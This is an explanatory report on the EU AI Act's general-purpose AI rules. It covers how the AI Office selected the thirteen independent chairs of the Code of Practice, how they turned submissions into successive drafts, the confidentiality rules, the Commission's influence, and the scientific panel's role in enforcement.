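# Independent experts in the EU's general-purpose AI rules: the code of practice chairs and the scientific panel

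## The general-purpose AI rules and the places where outside experts enter them

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its Chapter V regulates general-purpose AI models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT. Two groups of outside experts have had formal roles under that chapter. Thirteen independent experts wrote the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document of July 2025 that sets out how a company can meet its duties. A scientific panel of 60 experts, in office since 1 June 2026, advises the European Commission, the EU's executive, on enforcing those duties.

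### Models, providers and systemic risk

Most of the Act regulates AI by what people use it for. According to the European Commission's online guide to the law, *AI Act*, it bans some practices outright, such as social scoring, and places heavy duties on high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applicants' CVs. A general-purpose AI (GPAI) model is hard to regulate this way because it has no single use. The Act defines it as a model of "significant generality" that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can build into many kinds of product. A chatbot is an AI system, while the trained model inside it is the GPAI model. A firm that builds on someone else's model can hardly meet its own legal duties unless the model's maker explains how the model behaves, and the Commission gives this as a reason for regulating models.

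The duties fall on the provider, which is the person, company or public body that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. They apply whether or not the provider charges for the model, and wherever it is based. A company that fine-tunes another firm's model, meaning it trains the model a little further for its own purposes, does not automatically take on a provider's duties.

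Chapter V places extra obligations on providers whose models carry systemic risk. The Act defines this as a risk specific to "high-impact capabilities", those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, with significant effects on the EU market or on society. Because capabilities are hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic. This threshold is easy to apply because a provider can count the operations before anyone has tested the model. But the count doesn't measure capabilities directly, and a developer with a more efficient training method may reach the same capabilities below the threshold. Article 51 lets the Commission move the threshold as the technology changes.

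### What Articles 53 and 55 require

The European Commission's *Article 53* gives the current wording of the four duties that apply to every provider of a GPAI model. The provider must keep technical documentation on the model, covering its training, testing and evaluation results, and give it to the authorities on request. It must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, in particular for finding and respecting notices in which rightsholders reserve their rights. It must also publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content it used for training. Providers who release a model under a free and open-source licence, and make its parameters and architecture public, are exempt from the two documentation duties unless the model carries systemic risk.

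Under Article 55, providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate the models, assess and mitigate the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models with adequate cybersecurity. Shortly before enforcement began, the Commission named cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights as risks that these providers must address, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

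These articles leave many details open. Article 53 requires a copyright policy but does not specify which machine-readable signals a web crawler must obey. Article 55 requires providers to mitigate systemic risk without defining how much risk may remain. Neither a company's engineers nor an inspector could work from the text alone, so whoever filled in the details would decide much of what the law meant in practice.

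### Why the detail went into a code

General wording suits a field that changes this fast, because precise technical rules would soon be out of date. The code of practice that supplements it came about more by accident. The Commission's original 2021 proposal contained no rules on GPAI models. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the Council and the European Parliament each drew up rules in a hurry, but neither text included a code of practice. The Council, where the member states' governments sit, wanted to extend the requirements for high-risk AI to general-purpose systems once the Commission had adopted a further act to that effect. The Parliament wanted general principles and concrete statutory duties for what it called foundation models, along with a regular dialogue between the AI Office and the companies.

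Codes entered the Act during the trilogue, the closed negotiation in which Parliament, Council and Commission settle the final wording of a law. No public record of the negotiation exists, but the idea most likely came from a "non-paper", an informal position document, that France, Germany and Italy circulated in November 2023. The three governments objected to subjecting foundation models to "un-tested norms" and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" in the meantime, possibly followed by European standards. The only evidence for this link is that the final Act has much the same sequence, with codes first and standards later.

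In the three governments' version, self-regulation would presumably have left the drafting to the companies. The Act is vaguer about who writes the codes. Under Article 56, the AI Office "shall encourage and facilitate" the drawing-up of codes and may invite providers and national authorities to take part. Civil society groups, businesses, academics and other stakeholders, including "independent experts", have a lesser role and may "support" the work. The article doesn't mention independent experts anywhere else, and nothing in it provides for outsiders to draft the code, as the thirteen chairs and vice-chairs did.

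The same article lists what a code should cover at a minimum, including the type, nature and sources of the systemic risks and the procedures for assessing and managing them. It also set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the code, nine months after the Act entered into force. If no adequate code existed by 2 August 2025, the Commission could impose common rules of its own. Companies that disliked the idea of a code had to consider that the Commission's rules might be worse.

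EU product law usually leaves this kind of detail to harmonised standards, which are technical specifications that European standardisation bodies write at the Commission's request. These bodies work slowly and by consensus. When the code came out, the Commission had not yet requested a standard for GPAI models. In *The European Union's AI code of practice*, a briefing for members of the European Parliament, Marcelin and Apraxine (2025) expected standards "in a few years". Until they arrive, the code is the only detailed text of its kind that a provider can sign up to, so its drafters have more influence than one might expect with a voluntary code.

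### What a code is worth in law

A provider that complies with a harmonised standard enjoys a presumption of conformity, so the authorities must assume that it meets the duties the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. A code gives no such presumption. Under Article 53(4), a provider "may rely on" a code to demonstrate compliance, but the Commission can still find, case by case, that a signatory has broken the law. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, describes codes in its recitals as having "limited legal effect" and gives this as a reason for simplifying how they come into use.

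Signing the code still has practical benefits. The Commission has promised to focus its supervision of signatories on whether they keep their commitments under the code, and it may count those commitments in a company's favour when it sets a fine. A provider that does not sign has the same duties, but it must show "alternative adequate means of compliance" and can expect more requests for information. Meta refused to sign. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must prove by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright requirements, as the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* notes.

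The code's three chapters follow the structure of the law. The transparency and copyright chapters serve the duties in Article 53 and concern every provider, while the safety and security chapter serves Article 55 and concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models. The experts had little role in one Article 53 duty, the training summary. Article 56 lists the summary's level of detail as a matter for a code, but the AI Office wrote the template in-house. The template carries more legal force than anything in the code, because all providers have to use it, including those that haven't signed the code.

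### The bodies that apply the rules

The AI Office, which runs the system, is part of the European Commission. The Act's definition, which the law firm Osborne Clarke reprints in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), treats every reference to the AI Office as a reference to the Commission. The executive that organised the drafting of the code therefore also supervises the companies and fines them. The AI Office's technical staff is small for the task. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) put the unit that evaluates models at 36 people a few days before the enforcement powers began.

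The AI Board has one representative from each member state. It advises the Commission and helps keep the Act's application consistent across the EU. In August 2025, the Board and the AI Office both judged that the code adequately covered the Act's obligations.

Two further bodies bring in people from outside government. The Advisory Forum, under Article 67, gives the Board and the Commission technical advice from companies, start-ups, civil society groups and academia. Its membership is meant to balance commercial and non-commercial interests, so members may have a stake in the outcome. The scientific panel, under Article 68, has up to 60 members, who are selected by the Commission for their expertise and must be independent of AI providers. The panel supports the AI Office in enforcing the GPAI rules and can send it a formal warning about a model, called a qualified alert.

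The panel has a firmer legal footing than the chairs had. An article of the Act establishes the panel and states its tasks, whereas the AI Office chose to create the chairs' role for one drafting process. Even so, the panel can only advise and warn, while the chairs produced a text that companies now follow.

### From entry into force to enforcement

The GPAI rules took effect in stages, and the experts' work fell between them.

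| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| 30 September 2024 | Work on the code opens with an online meeting of nearly 1,000 participants |
| 2 May 2025 | The Act's deadline for the code passes without a final text |
| 10 July 2025 | The Commission publishes the code |
| 1 August 2025 | The AI Office and the AI Board publish their adequacy assessment |
| 2 August 2025 | The duties begin to apply to providers that place new models on the market |
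| 1 June 2026 | The scientific panel's 60 members take up their appointments |
| 27 July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers over GPAI providers begin |
| 2 August 2027 | Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 must comply |

From August 2025 to August 2026, providers had legal duties, but the Commission had no power to punish a breach. In its questions and answers on the code, the Commission said that if a signatory had not yet carried out every commitment during this period, the AI Office would assume good faith and help it towards full compliance. This grace period, as Stan (2026) calls it in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, ended on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now demand documents and information (Article 91), evaluate a model and require access to it (Article 92), and order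 a provider to take corrective measures or restrict the model's availability (Article 93). Fines under Article 101 can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Digital Omnibus became law six days before these powers began. It postponed most of the rules on high-risk AI to December 2027 and August 2028, but did not change the GPAI timetable. It also did not change the articles most relevant here, which cover systemic risk and providers' duties (51 to 55), the Board, the Advisory Forum and the scientific panel (65 to 68), alerts and investigations (90 to 93), and fines (101).

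The Omnibus rewrote Article 56(6), which covers the assessment of codes. Under the original text, the AI Office and the Board assessed a code together. The Commission could then give it "general validity" throughout the EU by approving it through an implementing act, a binding decision subject to a vote by member states' representatives. The Omnibus abolished that second step and gave the assessment to the Commission alone, which must take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion. The first code was assessed under the old rule. The AI Office is to review the code at least every two years, and when a revised version comes up for assessment, the member states will give an opinion rather than share in the decision.

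The other relevant changes are smaller. Article 64 now entitles the AI Office to adequate resources, within the limits of the EU budget. Under Article 69, member states that call on the panel's experts may have to pay for the advice, at the same rate as the Commission. A new Article 75a lets the AI Office appoint independent external experts and auditors to help it supervise certain AI systems, mainly those that a GPAI provider builds on its own model.

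After the amendments, Article 53(4) still refers to an "approved" code, although the procedure for approving one no longer exists. The Omnibus addresses this in a recital, under which providers should be able to rely on any code the Commission has assessed as adequate.

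## How the code's thirteen chairs and vice-chairs were chosen

The AI Act did not settle who would write the code, and in the early summer of 2024 the model providers seemed likely to write it. According to the Dutch IT news site Computable, seven members of the European Parliament (MEPs) objected that the Commission initially planned to involve only the providers. The seven, who included Kim van Sparrentak and other negotiators of the Act, feared that Big Tech would in effect write its own rules. ANSA's *AI office must open to society, academia, businesses* (2024) reported a July letter in which a group of MEPs told the AI Office to involve civil society and academia as well as companies.

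The AI Office then opened the process to all these groups and put independent experts in charge of the drafting. It had a precedent in the EU's 2018 Code of Practice on Disinformation. Critics thought the companies had promised the bare minimum in the first version. After a stern review, the Commission brought in civil society and pushed the participants to appoint an independent academic as chair. In *Pivotal moment for EU AI regulation*, an August 2024 Euronews opinion article, Zenner and Kutterer call this experience the AI Office's blueprint. They also credit Thierry Breton, then a commissioner, with suggesting codes for GPAI models. The idea could still have come from the non-paper by France, Germany and Italy, since Breton may have suggested a familiar model for what the three governments wanted.

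The outside experts who chaired the GPAI code's discussions also drafted its text. Under the EU's data protection and platform laws, companies draw up their own codes of conduct, sometimes with consultants they hire and control. No other non-legislative EU instrument seems to have left the writing to outside experts in this way, so the choice of experts mattered more than usual.

### The call of 30 July 2024

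The AI Office opened its call for participants two days before the Act entered into force and closed it on 25 August, giving candidates less than four weeks to apply. Companies and organisations that wanted a place in the plenary, the online assembly of all participants, used the same application form as academics who wanted to lead one of its four working groups. The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) set three criteria for chairs and vice-chairs.

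The first criterion was expertise in the topics of any of the four groups. Candidates could show it through publications, academic posts, research projects, awards or professional experience. The AI Office did not require a particular degree or a minimum number of years in the field, so a doctoral student could qualify.

Candidates also had to show that they could do the job, for instance through experience in condensing submissions from many parties or moderating large discussions. They had to be available every week from September 2024 to April 2025, with some periods of intensive work.

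The third criterion was independence. A chair could have no financial or other interest that might affect their impartiality, and had to commit to acting in the public interest. Each candidate sent a CV and a declaration of any direct or indirect interests related to the code. The AI Office said only that it "might" publish the declarations of those it appointed.

The call's rule on EU presence also greatly influenced the selection. Companies could join the plenary only if they had operations in the EU or could demonstrate plans for them, and civil society groups needed an establishment there. Academics and other independent experts needed no EU presence, and they took part as individuals rather than as representatives of their employers.

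The AI Office alone made the appointments. The call gave the member states, the Parliament and the plenary no say in them, and it mentions neither a selection committee nor any weighting of the three criteria. The future enforcer of the rules therefore picked the people who wrote the code, which weakens any claim that the chairs were independent of the regulator. We can infer little from this about their independence from the companies, which was the MEPs' main worry in July.

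According to the call, the chairs' "main task" was to synthesise other participants' submissions, moderate discussions and help with the drafting. Zenner and Kutterer, however, called the chairs the "de facto pen holders" and expected them to have a lot of influence.

### What the parliamentarians asked

Kai Zenner ran the office of Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat MEP, and had worked on the AI Act negotiations at technical level. Cornelia Kutterer was managing director of the consultancy Considerati and advised SaferAI, an organisation that specialises in AI risk management. Neither was an MEP, but their article remains the fullest public statement from around the Parliament of what a good selection would look like.

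They wanted the AI Office to choose "by merit", meaning both strong technical, socio-technical or governance expertise on GPAI models and practical experience of running committees at European or international level. Independence mattered to them because they expected the providers to dominate the drafting anyway, through extra workshops that other participants could not attend. A chair with ties to one side would have upset the balance further.

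Zenner and Kutterer thought strong EU representation was important because the code should focus on EU values. But they also wanted leading experts on AI safety, many of whom worked outside the EU, and a good number of these had applied. The article presents appointing them as a gain for the EU, because well-known international names would lend the code legitimacy and make it easier for foreign companies to accept. The last argument was partly tactical, since almost all the companies that the safety rules would cover were American and none of them had to sign.

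Zenner and Kutterer expected the names in mid-September. On 24 September, six days before the first plenary, the Commission had still not announced them. Bertuzzi (2024), in *EU lawmakers question commission's selection of chairs*, reported that three MEPs were asking how the Commission was making the appointments, and that a change in the Commission's leadership might have disrupted the process. The three MEPs (Voss, the German liberal Svenja Hahn and the Dutch Green van Sparrentak) came from different political groups that often disagree about technology regulation, so their question seems unlikely to have been an attempt to make the code more or less favourable to business.

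According to Kroet (2024), in *European Commission appoints 13 experts to draft AI Code*, the MEPs Van Sparrentak, Hahn and Voss asked the Commission how it was selecting the chairs and how those chairs could deliver an adequate code in so little time. They had already raised the choice of the AI Office's director. Their *Selection procedure for and profile of the director* (2024) asked for an international expert with a proven track record and a trusted reputation. In both cases they seem to have feared that the Commission would fill an influential post without an open process and choose someone who lacked the standing for it.

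The Commission had not replied when it announced the thirteen names on 30 September, a few hours before the chairs began work. Parltrack, a website that tracks the Parliament's documents, lists the formal question on the appointments under 5 December 2024 in *6 Written questions of Axel VOSS*. By then the chairs had published a first draft, and it was too late for an answer to change who wrote the code.

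On the page that introduced the chairs, the Commission said briefly that the selection "prioritised expertise, independence, and ensuring geographical diversity and gender balance". Geographical diversity and gender balance were not among the criteria in the call, although Zenner and Kutterer had predicted that the Commission would consider them, as the EU usually does. The Commission did not mention the ability to run a large process, which had been a criterion. It also did not explain why it had preferred these thirteen to the other applicants.

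### The thirteen appointees

The table is based on the biographies in the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* and gives each person's main discipline in a word or two. The first working group dealt with transparency and copyright and had a co-chair and a vice-chair for each subject. The other three groups each covered some of the duties of providers whose models carry systemic risk.

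| Working group | Name and nationality | Role | Discipline | Affiliation in September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Transparency and copyright | Nuria Oliver (Spain) | Co-chair, transparency | Computer science | ELLIS Alicante Foundation, Spain |
| 1. Transparency and copyright | Alexander Peukert (Germany) | Co-chair, copyright | Law | Goethe University Frankfurt, Germany |
| 1. Transparency and copyright | Rishi Bommasani (US) | Vice-chair, transparency | Computer science | Stanford University, US |
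| 1. Transparency and copyright | Céline Castets-Renard (France) | Vice-chair, copyright | Law | University of Ottawa, Canada |
| 2. Risk identification and assessment | Matthias Samwald (Austria) | Chair | Computer science, medicine | Medical University of Vienna, Austria |
| 2. Risk identification and assessment | Marta Ziosi (Italy) | Vice-chair | AI governance | University of Oxford, UK |
| 2. Risk identification and assessment | Alexander Zacherl (Germany) | Vice-chair | Systems design | None (independent) |
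| 3. Technical risk mitigation | Yoshua Bengio (Canada) | Chair | Computer science | Université de Montréal and Mila, Canada |
| 3. Technical risk mitigation | Daniel Privitera (Italy and Germany) | Vice-chair | AI policy | KIRA Center, Germany |
| 3. Technical risk mitigation | Nitarshan Rajkumar (Canada) | Vice-chair | Computer science | University of Cambridge, UK |
| 4. Internal risk management and governance | Marietje Schaake (Netherlands) | Chair | Technology policy | Stanford University, US |
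| 4. Internal risk management and governance | Markus Anderljung (Sweden) | Vice-chair | AI governance | Center for a New American Security, US |
| 4. Internal risk management and governance | Anka Reuel (Germany) | Vice-chair | Computer science | Stanford University, US |

Only two of the thirteen, Peukert and Castets-Renard, were lawyers, and both worked on copyright. Six were computer scientists or AI researchers: Oliver, Bommasani, Samwald, Bengio, Rajkumar and Reuel. Zacherl, a systems designer who had worked at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind and helped build the technical research team of the UK's AI Safety Institute, could be counted as a seventh. The remaining four came from policy and governance. These labels are rough, since Bommasani studies the social effects of AI models and Reuel works on the technical side of governance.

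The shortage of lawyers meant that eleven people without a legal specialism wrote the two chapters on transparency and on safety and security, which companies use to show that they comply with the AI Act. They had to rely on the AI Office for legal advice throughout. There was also a gap in cybersecurity, which the AI Office had assigned to the third working group. None of that group's three biographies mentions any work on it.

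Eight of the thirteen worked at institutions outside the EU. Three were at Stanford, two at British universities and two at Canadian ones. The Commission listed the eighth, Anderljung, as a fellow of an American think tank, and he also had ties to GovAI, a British research organisation. Four worked at institutions in the EU, and Zacherl had no affiliation. Of the nine who drafted the rules on systemic risk, only Samwald and Privitera worked at an institution in the EU.

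Ten of the thirteen were EU citizens, though six of those ten worked abroad or, in Zacherl's case, for no institution. The Commission spoke of geographical diversity, and the ten came from seven member states, but all seven are in western, northern or southern Europe and none joined the EU after 1995. Three of the five chairs and co-chairs worked at institutions in the EU, compared with one of the eight vice-chairs. Five of the thirteen were women.

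The foreign addresses are weak evidence that American companies had captured the process, because a chair at Stanford or Montréal is not an employee of OpenAI or Google. They are better evidence of where the expertise was. Campos (2025), the founder of SaferAI, says in his talk *The EU Code of Practice* that few people know much about the most advanced AI models and fewer still about managing their risks. He regards the choice of experts as an important reason for what he considers a major success. Campos isn't a neutral judge, since his organisation had long argued for the kind of risk management now in the code, but it is hard to dispute that the field is small. The AI Office was therefore choosing from a circle in which many people knew one another. Zacherl and Rajkumar had both helped to set up the UK's AI Safety Institute. Privitera was lead writer of the International Scientific Report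 on the Safety of Advanced AI, and Oliver sat on its advisory panel.

The group meets Zenner and Kutterer's test of merit fairly well on knowledge and less evenly on committee experience. Bengio had won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. Schaake had spent ten years as an MEP, Peukert had chaired the European Copyright Society, and Privitera had led the writing of a report with 75 authors. Rajkumar and Reuel were still doctoral candidates, and Ziosi had only recently finished her doctorate. Their youth does not disqualify them in a field this new, and Rajkumar had already advised a British cabinet minister. But vice-chairs this early in their careers would have to stand up to the legal departments of some of the world's largest companies.

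### Unpaid work

The AI Office did not pay the chairs. It had warned candidates to expect a weekly commitment with intensive phases until April 2025, but the work went on until July. Campos describes ten months of "pretty intense drafting".

Unpaid work on this scale is possible mainly for people with a salary or stipend from elsewhere and an employer who tolerates the absence. Twelve of the thirteen had institutional backing. A self-employed lawyer or engineer, or an academic with a heavy teaching load, would have found the post much harder to accept. The terms therefore narrowed the field before the AI Office reviewed any CVs.

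One advantage of the arrangement was that the chairs could disagree with the Commission without risking a fee. But in practice the chairs' employers and their funders paid for the drafting of an EU document, which made it more important to know who those funders were. The later allegations about money from the effective altruism movement, a philanthropic network with a strong interest in AI risk, start from this point.

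Under the terms of the call, the chairs also had no staff of their own. A contractor chosen by the AI Office was to handle logistics and could help consolidate the submissions. Hundreds of written comments arrived in every round, so the unpaid drafters depended heavily on whoever sorted them.

### Confidentiality until 2030

Every chair had to sign a declaration that forbids them to disclose details of the drafting process for five years after the code's publication, unless the AI Office agrees in writing. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) dates publication to 10 July 2025, so the ban runs to 10 July 2030. The call for candidates stated that the role was unpaid and required a declaration of interests, but it did not mention this duty of confidentiality.

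Confidentiality made companies more likely to explain how they test and secure their models, and it let officials comment on drafts without their remarks appearing in the press. A shorter ban on disclosure, or one limited to business secrets, might have served the same purpose.

The ban on disclosure makes the process hard to check afterwards. If a critic claims that a company or the Commission had a particular measure struck out, the chairs know whether this is true, but they need written permission to go into detail from the AI Office, which may itself have been involved. The ban also protects the chairs less than it might seem to, because a chair who resisted pressure cannot easily prove it. Outsiders can compare the published drafts to see what changed, but they can rarely tell who wanted the change.

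The AI Office has to review the code at least every two years, so two reviews should fall due before the five-year ban ends. The people who revise the text, and any company that disputes its meaning with the Commission, will not have a full account from the people who wrote it.

### The coordinating chair who was never named

In its call, the AI Office had planned to give one chair the central role of keeping the text coherent and consolidating all four groups' drafts, in close cooperation with the Office. The European Commission repeated the plan in an invitation from the same summer, *Have Your Say on Trustworthy General-Purpose AI*. Zenner and Kutterer mentioned the role only as a possibility, for an additional ninth chair. The list of 30 September included no such chair, and the AI Office never designated one.

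The groups began with a single draft document and ended with three separately authored chapters, each in its own style. The three groups on systemic risk did merge their work into one chapter, so the experts could coordinate where their subjects overlapped. Copyright and safety needed less coordination because the Act keeps those duties separate. A coordinating chair would probably have made the text more uniform, but would also have had power over a range of subjects in which no single candidate was fully expert.

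The split left it unclear whether the thirteen had written one code or three, and made it easier for a provider to sign only part of the text, as xAI did. The AI Office may not have foreseen this legal consequence.

The job of keeping an overview fell to the AI Office. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a web page from March 2025, describes the office's "pivotal role", which includes "coordinating the discussions and documenting the outcomes". An independent expert was meant to share this role, according to the call. Without one, the AI Office dealt with several small teams of experts, none of which had authority over the full text, and no chair could speak or answer for the whole code.

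## How the chairs turned submissions into a text

The chairs took up their posts on 30 September 2024. The AI Office had just closed a public consultation on the code, which received 427 submissions. The chairs used these to write a first draft, then rewrote it three times, each time after a round of written comments and online meetings.

### Three drafts and a final text

| Version | Date | Written feedback behind it | Form |
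|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 427 consultation responses | One document of 36 pages, with 22 measures divided into sub-measures |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 354 responses to the first draft | One document of 66 pages, with 21 commitments, each with measures and performance indicators |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 336 responses to the second draft | Four documents, with 18 commitments and no performance indicators |
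| Final text | 10 July 2025 | Comments on the third draft, due by 30 March | Three chapters |

The chairs had about six weeks for the first draft. In their opening statement to the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), they called it "light in detail". They wanted broad agreement on structure and principles first, and they said they had lacked time for detailed proposals. They also included open questions in the draft on points they had not yet decided. Participants had two weeks to comment, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024), and the working groups met in the first week.

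On the European Commission's feedback form, respondents gave each measure and sub-measure one of four ratings, from removing it entirely to "close to where it needs to be". They could then explain the rating, suggest improvements and propose a performance indicator. Answers on transparency and copyright were limited to 2,000 characters each, and answers on the list of systemic risks and on risk assessment to 500, or roughly 80 words. This format makes hundreds of responses easy to sort and quickly shows the drafters how unpopular a measure is. It is less suited to arguing that the whole approach is wrong, although respondents could also comment on the draft as a whole and upload documents.

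The chairs then had three weeks to deal with 354 responses. They acknowledged in the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) that they might not have got to the passages that hadn't changed, and that they could still drop suggestions they had taken up. A participant whose comment wasn't reflected in the draft therefore couldn't tell whether the chairs had rejected it. Notes at the end of some commitments explained the main changes, but only in general terms.

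The chairs used such comments to revise the rules on the Safety and Security Framework, the document in which a provider sets out how it will assess and reduce systemic risks. The framework was a single measure in the first draft, and some respondents found its scope and structure unclear. In the second draft, the chairs made it a commitment with six measures and gathered the requirements that had been scattered through the text. They also added performance indicators, such as the percentage of identified risks for which the provider had defined an unacceptable level, with a target of 100%. In the third draft, they cut the commitment to a short paragraph and put the details in a separate document.

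The chairs removed all the performance indicators from the third draft and strengthened the reporting commitments instead. The AI Office's original call had asked for indicators only "as appropriate". The loss was probably small, because many of the indicators measured whether a company had written something down, so a provider that had chosen its risk levels badly could still have scored 100%.

The change from measures to commitments was partly one of tone. In *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, an analysis for the Washington think tank CSIS, Laura Caroli notes that the second draft mostly replaced "signatories will" with "signatories commit to". She takes this as a sign that the chairs wanted to stress that the code was voluntary. Not all the requirements became milder, however. The first draft required companies to reassess their safety framework every year, and the second required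 it every six months.

Splitting the text into several documents brought it closer to the law. The Act deals with systemic risk in a single article, but the AI Office had divided the subject among three working groups. By the third draft, these groups shared a 61-page section with drawings and a glossary. The transparency section came with a form for documenting a model. The two law professors responsible for copyright had written their section in dense legal language.

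The third draft and the final text were both late. The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) scheduled the third draft for the week of 17 February 2025, but it came out more than two weeks late. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* (2025) attributes this delay to the chairs. The final text was due in May and came out in July. Goethe University's *AI Regulation Made in Frankfurt*, an article about Peukert's part in the work, attributes the second delay mainly to the coordination needed between the drafters, the AI Office and other Commission departments.

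More than fourteen weeks passed between the deadline for comments on the third draft and the final text, the longest such interval in the process. Meetings continued, but the chairs did not publish a fourth draft. The public can compare the third draft with the final code but cannot see the steps in between, when the Commission was heavily involved.

In its questions and answers on the code, the European Commission counts more than 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops over the whole process. The consultation and the first two drafts drew 1,117 submissions, so roughly 500 came later, presumably mostly on the third draft.

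### What the chairs could decide

In its call, the European AI Office told participants to look for common ground, which it considered essential for "reaching consensus". It placed no such duty on the chairs, and no rule required a vote or a minimum level of support. The chairs were free to adopt measures that most participants rejected, and according to Peukert, they did. Outsiders can't easily check which measures these were, because the written responses are confidential.

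A vote would have made little sense. Caroli reports in CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* that academics and individual experts made up more than two-thirds of those at the first plenary, and model providers 4%. Majority voting would have let the academics and experts write the companies' rules, while requiring unanimity would have given every company and rightsholder group a veto. Letting the chairs decide avoided both problems but made the outcome depend on the judgement of thirteen people.

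The chairs used a list of drafting principles, which they had written themselves, instead of a voting rule. Measures had to suit their purpose, be necessary, and impose no excessive burden. They were to be stricter for graver risks and simpler for small companies. They also had to be hard to circumvent and specific enough for a provider to know what to do. One technique the chairs proposed was the "if-then" requirement, which calls for a certain safeguard once a model reaches a certain capability. Participants could cite the principles in their arguments, but the principles restricted the chairs only loosely, since both a strict and a lenient version of a measure can pass as proportionate.

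The chairs used this freedom in the dispute over external assessors, outside experts who test a model before its release. Providers feared that a requirement to use them would amount to a licensing system, while organisations concerned with AI's long-term dangers wanted external assessment to be mandatory. In the second draft, as CSIS describes it, the chairs limited these assessments to residual cases and included a decision tree to identify them. In the third draft, they moved towards the stricter position. In Verfassungsblog's *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (2025), Martin Ebers interprets that draft as requiring providers of models with systemic risk to obtain external assessments before release. He objects that the Act contains no such duty and that a code may only clarify existing ones.

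His objection points to a legal limit on the chairs' discretion. They also faced a practical limit. Their text had no legal effect until the Commission and the AI Board had found it adequate, and it would have been of little use if no major provider had signed it. The chairs could therefore overrule any single participant, but they could not ignore the Commission or all the large companies together.

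### Standards bodies and other EU codes

The table compares the GPAI code with other EU instruments that turn general duties into detailed rules: harmonised standards and the codes of conduct under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms.

| Instrument | Who writes it | Route to agreement | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPAI code of practice | Independent experts appointed by the AI Office | The chairs decide on the text, providers may sign it, and the Commission and the AI Board assess it | A way to demonstrate compliance |
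| Harmonised standard | European standardisation bodies, at the Commission's request | Consensus in a working group | Presumption of conformity |
| GDPR code of conduct | Organisations that handle personal data, or their associations | The drafters keep control, and a supervisory authority approves the code | A way to demonstrate compliance |
| DSA code of conduct | Online platforms and other stakeholders | The drafters keep control | Voluntary commitments, with independent audits of the largest platforms that sign |

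The convenor, who leads a standards working group, has a job similar to a chair's. Convenors also prepare drafts and run meetings, but they must secure consensus. This takes time, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) gives the Act's short timetable as the reason the legislature chose a code for GPAI models. The final version was late, but it still came out little more than nine months after the chairs started. They could hardly have managed this if they had needed some 1,000 participants to agree.

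In GDPR and DSA codes, the companies that will follow the rules control the wording and take responsibility for the result. Under the DSA, outside auditors then check whether very large platforms keep the commitments they sign, according to the policy organisation interface. The GPAI code involved independent experts earlier, at the drafting stage.

Ebers regards the new method as a step backwards because a separate EU regulation sets out how standards bodies must work, while the code's drafters had only Article 56, which is vague about procedure. He also complains that many of the academics in charge had no legal training or experience with standards. Both points are fair. The Act does not fix how long participants have to comment or oblige the drafters to answer them. But Ebers goes too far in writing that the Parliament had no input and the member states no oversight. The European Commission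 lists meetings at which the chairs presented their work to national experts on 27 November 2024, to the AI Board on 10 December and to a working group of the Parliament the next day. These bodies could comment on the drafts but had no power to change them.

The AI Office used the same method for the Act's next code, on marking AI-generated content. The European Commission (2025) announced two working groups, whose chairs, appointed by the AI Office, would prepare the first draft.

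### What the AI Office kept for itself

The AI Office had shaped the first draft before it appointed the people who would write it. It chose the consultation questions and planned the sequence of drafts and meetings. According to its call, the list of systemic risks would also start from a proposal by the Office. It later published each draft on the Commission's website, which gave it control over timing.

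It also supplied the legal advice, sometimes together with the Commission's copyright unit. Only two of the chairs were lawyers, so this advice must have carried great weight. An official who tells a computer scientist that a measure goes beyond the Act may well end the discussion, even if another lawyer would have disagreed.

The Commission's influence went beyond advice. According to a Goethe University article, no draft appeared without prior coordination involving the Commission's hierarchy, which sometimes gave detailed feedback, and the Commission's influence on the code "can hardly be overstated". This account comes from a drafter's own university, and it fits poorly with the Commission's description of each draft as "written by independent experts". The chairs may well have decided most points themselves, but they knew officials would read the text before the public did.

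The chairs handled some subjects only in part or not at all. The main one was the template for the public summary of training data. In its 2024 call, the AI Office had allowed for the code to add detail to the template. But the feedback form for the first draft excluded the subject, and in early 2025 participants could comment only on the AI Office's preliminary ideas for the template, until 31 January. By March, the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) described the template as proceeding "in parallel and independently from the Code". Caroli had criticised the template's absence from the second draft.

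The AI Office also kept for itself the question of who the rules would apply to. It planned separate guidelines on what counts as a GPAI model and when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider. The chairs therefore had to write the systemic-risk rules without knowing exactly how many companies the rules would affect. They assumed the number would be small and warned that they might have to change the draft significantly if it was not.

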